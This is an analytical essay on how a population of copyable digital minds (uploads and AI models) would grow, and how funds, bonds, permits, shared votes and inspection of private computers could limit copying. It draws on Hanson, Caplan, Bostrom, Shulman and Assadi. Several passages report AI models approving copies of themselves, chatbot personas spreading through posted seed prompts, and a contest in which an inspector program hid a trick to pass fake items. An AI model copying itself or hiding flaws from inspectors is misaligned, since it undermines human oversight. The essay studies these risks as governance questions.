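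Slow growth in the number of machines would not delay a willing majority for long. Restrained minds never copy, so every additional machine would go to a willing one. The two groups would be equal in size once the number of machines had doubled. If that number grew by 6 per cent a year, roughly twice the recent growth rate of the world economy, doubling would take about 12 years. After 40 years, willing copiers would make up 90 per cent of the population.

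A slow-growing economy would, however, give minds more time to become restrained. If 1 per cent of willing copiers became restrained each month while the number of machines grew by 6 per cent a year, willing copiers would level off at about a third of the population. The population would still grow by 6 per cent a year, because that third could easily make enough copies to fill every new machine.

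If the number of machines were fixed, a new copy could run only by taking over a machine that another mind was using. Suppose the wage is 200 a month. The lawyer who needs 20 to live on could pay up to 180 in rent, but a copy willing to live on 5 could pay 195. Shulman pointed out that uploads with nothing but their wages could be priced out of existence this way. An upload that owned its machine could keep running on it, or could rent it out and live on the proceeds while running more slowly elsewhere. The renters would be in a Malthusian state, and the owners would be like landlords in a crowded farming country.

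Settling other planets and stars would not remove the limit. Bostrom noted that even if people expanded in all directions at the speed of light, their resources would grow only roughly with the square of the time elapsed. To get a hundred times the resources, they would have to expand for ten times as long, while a population that doubles every month grows a hundredfold in less than seven months.

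### Which humans would be copied

Hanson often reasons that ems would behave in a certain way because humans usually do, yet he also expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs. Caplan's most important objection was to ask why these would not be the most "robot-like" people available, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who are content to serve an employer.

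He later explained on Econlib (2016) how this might happen. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy, and most would not regard the copies as people. An employer could make a few dozen copies of a worker, threaten them with death to find out how much they could achieve, and then punish every later copy that did less. Employers would choose docile people to copy, so rebellion would be unlikely. If Caplan is right, a mind's owner would decide whether to copy it, and whether the mind wanted copies of itself would hardly matter.

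Hanson answered that human workers have always varied a good deal in how hard they work and how much they obey. Men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by comparing them with ourselves. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he added that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that he had found no research suggesting robot-like or tortured workers do best in modern jobs. Caplan's main counterexample was the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists worked under threat of execution and succeeded quickly.

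Low wages would also make slaves less profitable. If free ems would do a job for 45 a month and hardware costs 40, an owner who paid a slave nothing would save at most 5 a month. The saving would be larger if fear made slaves more productive, but the two economists disagree about whether it would.

Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged them 80 per cent wrong. By Hanson's count, Caplan disagreed with 12 of 19 claims, or 63 per cent, and half of those disagreements came from the assumption that ems would be robot-like. The exercise showed how much of Hanson's picture of em life depends on that assumption, though it did not settle who was right about it.

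The selection argument depends much less on whether Hanson or Caplan is right. Both expect almost all ems to descend from a tiny, unusual group of people. In Hanson's version, these people agree to be copied because they think the copies' lives will be worth living. In Caplan's, owners choose whom to copy based on profit. In both versions, the majority who are reluctant to be copied have little influence over the number of copies.

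The first people scanned might have some influence over how others treated their copies. Hanson points out in *Caplan Debate Status* that early scans would destroy the brain, so unless the scanners were willing to kill people against their will, they would need volunteers who expected decent treatment. Those volunteers could demand contracts, or refuse. But once a scan existed, whoever held the file could make as many copies as they had machines for, unless the law or good security stopped them.

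## Owners, shared incomes and permits: when copying is not the mind's own choice

The companies that own today's AI models decide how many copies to run. A society could also change the number of copies without owning the minds. It could pay every new mind an income from a shared fund, which would reward copying, or it could limit copying by law.

### The owners of today's AI models

The number of running copies of an AI model depends mostly on how much work people want from it. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers set around 950 AI agents to search a DNA database. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Most such copies run only until their task ends.

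Owners also decide which models stay available. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the company retires old models because the cost of offering models rises roughly in line with their number. Anthropic promised to keep the files of its released models and to interview each one when it is retired, but did not commit to acting on the preferences it recorded. Richer customers would probably buy more work from models, so under this arrangement wealth would tend to increase copying, whatever the models wanted.

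In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five models whether to approve a copy of themselves that would bring no practical benefit. The models approved 15 per cent of the time. They then trained versions of each model on plain statements about what "I" refers to, with nothing about wanting copies. Versions that learned to identify with something copyable, such as their goals, approved 42 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for versions that identified with a single running process.

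These choices were hypothetical, and such answers can depend on how the question is asked. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including running as parallel instances, in five question formats. Among the five models with complete results, about 88 per cent of the differences between models' preferences changed with the format.

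In 2025 some chatbot characters spread without an owner deciding to copy them. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described users, mostly of ChatGPT 4o, who believed they had awakened a conscious being. Many posted "seed" prompts online so that others could bring out similar characters. Lopez tried a few, and they worked about half the time. Characters that inspired more reposting presumably appeared in more conversations, which would make this a small case of selection for being copied. The evidence is anecdotal and mostly from Reddit. Characters can be selected this way without wanting to spread. *Persona Parasitology* points out that a character could sincerely want peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that selection has made aggressive.

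### A shared fund or the creator's own savings

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered a future in which no single power controls the world. According to *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's summary, he argued that if each new mind received resources from a common pool, the population would probably grow to the limit of those resources. Selection would favour the minds that reproduced most. A society could avoid this if new minds received their resources from their creators instead.

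Shulman and Bostrom apply a similar argument to a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, often proposed in case AI takes most human jobs. Suppose a fund pays out 2 billion a month in equal shares to a million humans and a thousand uploads. Each human needs 1,000 a month to live on, and each upload needs 40 for hardware. The number of uploads doubles every month, while the human population stays the same.

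| Month | Uploads | Monthly payment to each recipient | Share of the fund going to uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,998 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 1,938 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 256,000 | 1,592 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 988 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096,000 | 392 | 80% |
| 15 | 32,768,000 | 59 | 97% |

The scheme looks affordable for the first few months, but by month ten the payment is below the 1,000 a month that a human needs to live. The uploads can keep copying until there are about 49 million of them, when everyone receives 40 a month, just enough to pay for an upload's hardware. Doubling the fund would keep the payment above 1,000 for less than two extra months.

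If the fund paid according to need instead, humans would do worse. The 1,000 that supports one human for a month would run 25 uploads, so a rule that supported as many lives as possible would give the uploads everything. Paying only humans would protect them, but it would exclude minds that might matter just as much and need the money more. One member of the reading group suspected that people would avoid the problem by refusing to count virtual minds as persons.

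A shared fund would also make some copying profitable that would lose money in a market. In the earlier example of two upload families, one ran 100 idle copies at a cost of 4,000 a month and soon went bankrupt. With the payments in the first row of the table, the same copies would earn a profit of nearly 196,000 a month, so even a mind with no wish for copies might make some for the money.

Human welfare states have a mild version of this problem. Haredi births fell after Israel cut child allowances, which suggests such payments affect family size. But a child usually costs its parents far more than the state pays them, whereas an upload's copy could claim a payment and copy itself within a month.

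Now suppose that creators must give each copy 4,000 from their savings, which, earning 1 per cent a month, would pay for its hardware indefinitely. A copy that earned 200 a month in wages and spent 20 on itself could save enough to endow another copy in about 22 months. At a wage of 60, it would need more than eight years. Copying would slow as wages fell, and no copy would need the basic income.

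This would protect people who live on the fund or on their investments, but not those who live on wages. Each new upload lawyer would still compete with the existing ones, and its creator would not have to compensate them. A rich family of willing copiers could also keep growing as long as its wealth grew.

The rule might also fail if copies lost their endowments. A society would then have to either let them stop running or support them with public money. If creators expected the public to support their copies, they would have a reason to give each one as little as possible.

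### Bonds, permits and votes

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They think societies would then restrict reproduction, because even a few people making huge numbers of children they could not support would bankrupt any welfare system. They suggest that parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs before creating it, or that the state might issue a limited number of permits.

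A bond works like the endowment of 4,000, except that someone other than the creator could hold the money, so neither creator nor copy could lose it. Bonds limit copying to those who can pay, so if a society grew richer, more of its minds could afford copies, and the copying rate might rise.

Permits could keep population growth low however rich everyone became, but the makeup of the population would depend largely on who received them. Suppose there were a million uploads that never died, and only a thousand were willing to copy themselves. If the state issued permits for 1 per cent growth a year to whoever asked first, the willing copiers would take them all, because nobody else would want them. After about 70 years, there would be as many willing copiers as other uploads.

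If each mind instead had the right to make one copy per century and could not sell that right, this would take about 1,000 years. If copies had to share their original's right, it would take almost 100,000 years, because each willing family could add only one member per century, however large it became.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a similar rule for voting: a mind that duplicates itself might have to share its vote with its copies. Otherwise anyone who could afford enough copies could buy an election. In the earlier example, a thousand willing copiers became more than a billion minds in 20 months. With one vote each, those minds would have 99.9 per cent of the votes and could repeal any limit on copying. If each original copier and its copies shared one vote, the whole group would still have only 0.1 per cent.

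That would leave more than a million minds sharing one vote. This might seem fair while they agreed about everything, but copies diverge, and after a century some might have little in common except their origin. A fair system would presumably need a way for a copy to earn its own vote, which would give willing copiers a reason to make their copies as different as possible.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also argue that any society that can mass-produce minds loyal to a cause must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Regulating creation has the advantage of not producing a huge class of people with almost no political power.

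### China's one-child policy

The largest attempt to limit births by law was China's one-child policy, which the government introduced around 1980 and abandoned in 2015. Chinese women were having nearly six children each in 1970, about 2.7 in 1979 and 1.69 in 2010. Roughly three-quarters of the fall over those 40 years came before the policy. In 2015, the sociologists Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai used this early decline to challenge the government's claim that the policy had prevented 400 million births.

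The earlier fall was not entirely voluntary, because China's government put strong pressure on couples during the 1970s to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. But South Korea's fertility had fallen similarly by the early 1980s without a legal limit on births, so China's would probably have fallen a long way too.

After the policy ended, births rose briefly and then dropped again. Fertility was only 1.0 children per woman in 2023, though couples could legally have three. The law had mostly sped up a shift to smaller families that was already under way, and by the end few couples wanted more children than it allowed.

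The Chinese government tried to stop hundreds of millions of couples from having a second or third child. If most uploads disliked the idea of duplicates, a limit on copying would have to restrain far fewer people, because it would matter only to the minority who wanted copies.

But even one violation of a limit on copying could be much more serious than one violation of a limit on births. If one Chinese couple in a hundred had one child more than the law allowed, births would rise by about 1 per cent. A single upload that broke the law and doubled its family every month could have a thousand copies within ten months. The government also couldn't count on the demand for copies fading, because the copies would want more copies too.

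China's policy also shows what governments may do to enforce such a law. Officials fined families heavily and forced many women to have abortions or be sterilised. Because many parents wanted a son, far more boys were born than girls.

### Reproductive freedom

Many people think the state should not decide how many children someone has. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that restrictions on digital minds would violate reproductive freedom if a government imposed them on present-day humans. They also propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they run on. An upload of a woman who was free to have children could therefore ask why she lost that freedom when she moved to a computer.

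Bostrom and Shulman reply that the rule would depend on how fast someone can reproduce. It would apply equally to humans with the baby machine, so it need not discriminate against digital minds. They compare it to campaign finance laws, which restrict how billionaires and companies can use their freedom of speech because they could otherwise drown out everyone else.

This is a good argument for slowing copying, but it does not justify a ban. A ban would give uploads less freedom than humans have, even though stopping someone from copying a file is much less invasive than sterilising them.

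Giving uploads the same reproductive freedom as humans would not keep their numbers stable either. If they never died and each made one copy every 30 years, their population would grow about a thousandfold in three centuries. They would have to accept less reproductive freedom, accept shorter lives, or keep finding more resources.

Protecting the copies is another reason for some regulation. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a company or government that creates minds may have none of a parent's sympathy for them. They also think consent is not always enough protection, because an unusually compliant mind could agree to copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. A law could require that each copy have a decent life without limiting the number of copies, but this would make each copy more expensive, so there would probably be fewer copies.

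### Inspecting private computers

An upload could copy itself unseen on a private computer, whereas officials can often notice a pregnancy. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need to govern what happens on any hardware able to run digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned machines, partly to protect the minds inside them from abuse.

Such monitoring need not expose everyone's private life. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its program could be public, so anyone could check how it worked. But they warn that cryptography might also make some things easier to hide.

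Inspectors could shrink an illegal family of copies without finding every member at once. If the family doubles every month and inspectors then stop a share *d* of its members, its size is multiplied by 2(1 − *d*) each month, so it shrinks only if *d* is more than half. But if its members could get machines only fast enough to grow by 6 per cent a year, inspectors would need to find only about 6 per cent of them a year. The state might therefore do better to control the sale of machines, because factories are much harder to hide than files.

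The inspectors would still have to decide what to do with the copies they found. Ending them would mean killing adults for their originals' crime, though each copy might remember planning it. Letting them stay would reward the original. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies. This would discourage people from making them to win votes, but not from making them to earn money. The authorities could also run illegal copies very slowly until permits became available. That would be less cruel than ending them and would greatly reduce what they could earn.

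Threats of punishment might not work on Shulman's superorganisms, whose members would be willing to die for the group. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties might have to target the group's goals or its creators instead. Such a group could also spread across several countries, so no single government could stop it.

### Competition between states

If only one country limited copying, it would have fewer workers than its rivals and might become poorer and weaker. Bostrom and Shulman think the most ethically concerned countries and companies should not regulate themselves so heavily that they can no longer compete, and would prefer joint action.

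Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per area, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Digital minds that change through copying and competition could bring about another such future. Assadi argues that it is hard to see how the world could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defence.

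**World government.** A single world government could ban copying everywhere, leaving no rival to profit from allowing it, but no such government has ever existed. Assadi adds that even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If willing copiers had the machines, even a year's lapse in enforcement might end a limit on copying.

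**Coordination.** People can also protect a shared resource without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved to the next spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the system themselves.

Copying would be harder to police this way. A fisher could presumably see a boat in the wrong spot, but a government cannot easily see what another country's computers are running. States could use "treaty bots", AI systems designed to enforce an agreement, but each state would have to trust that the others had not hidden a flaw in them.

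Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that showed how difficult this can be. Contestants had to write apparently honest software for checking that a country was dismantling real nuclear weapons. The winning program contained a hidden trick that let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a weapon. A country could try to hide a similar trick in an inspector meant to count copies.

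**Defence.** A society that could easily defend itself could ignore its competitors. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents. Uploads that restrain their copying might survive in the same way. But they would not stop others from copying, so the average copying rate across all minds could still be high. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to unclaimed resources in space could quickly grow to dwarf the others, which would then be powerless in a conflict.

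Assadi gives a way to turn estimates of how likely these conditions are into a minimum probability of an evolutionary future, though he makes no such estimates himself. Suppose that future is certain if all three conditions fail. Someone who thinks each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the probability of it at 12.5 per cent or more. To get the minimum below 1 per cent, they would have to think each condition about 80 per cent likely to hold even if the earlier ones fail.

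### Whether a legal limit could last

A few willing copiers can undo voluntary restraint, but a law applies to everyone. A permit system that covered the whole world, limited families as well as individuals, and controlled the supply of machines could keep the copying rate low even if some minds always wanted more copies.

Digital minds might also be better than humans at keeping a law in force, because human officials retire and their successors may have different priorities. Bostrom and Shulman think that exact copies of minds committed to enforcing a treaty or constitution could make it extremely stable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority live well and want to uphold the rules. Faithful copying, which would otherwise help willing copiers take over, would then help preserve the limit on copying.

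The same methods could also keep a tyranny in power, and a government able to inspect every computer would be dangerous. People might reasonably decide that rapid copying was the smaller risk. Assadi likewise warns that attempts to prevent an evolutionary future could fail or create serious risks.

Laws could therefore keep the copying rate low for good, but this would require far more control than any government has had over human births. It would also differ from the human demographic transition, in which people wanted fewer descendants as they grew richer. China's fertility stayed low after the one-child policy ended because most couples no longer wanted large families. If a limit on copying ended, anyone still willing to make copies could start again at once.
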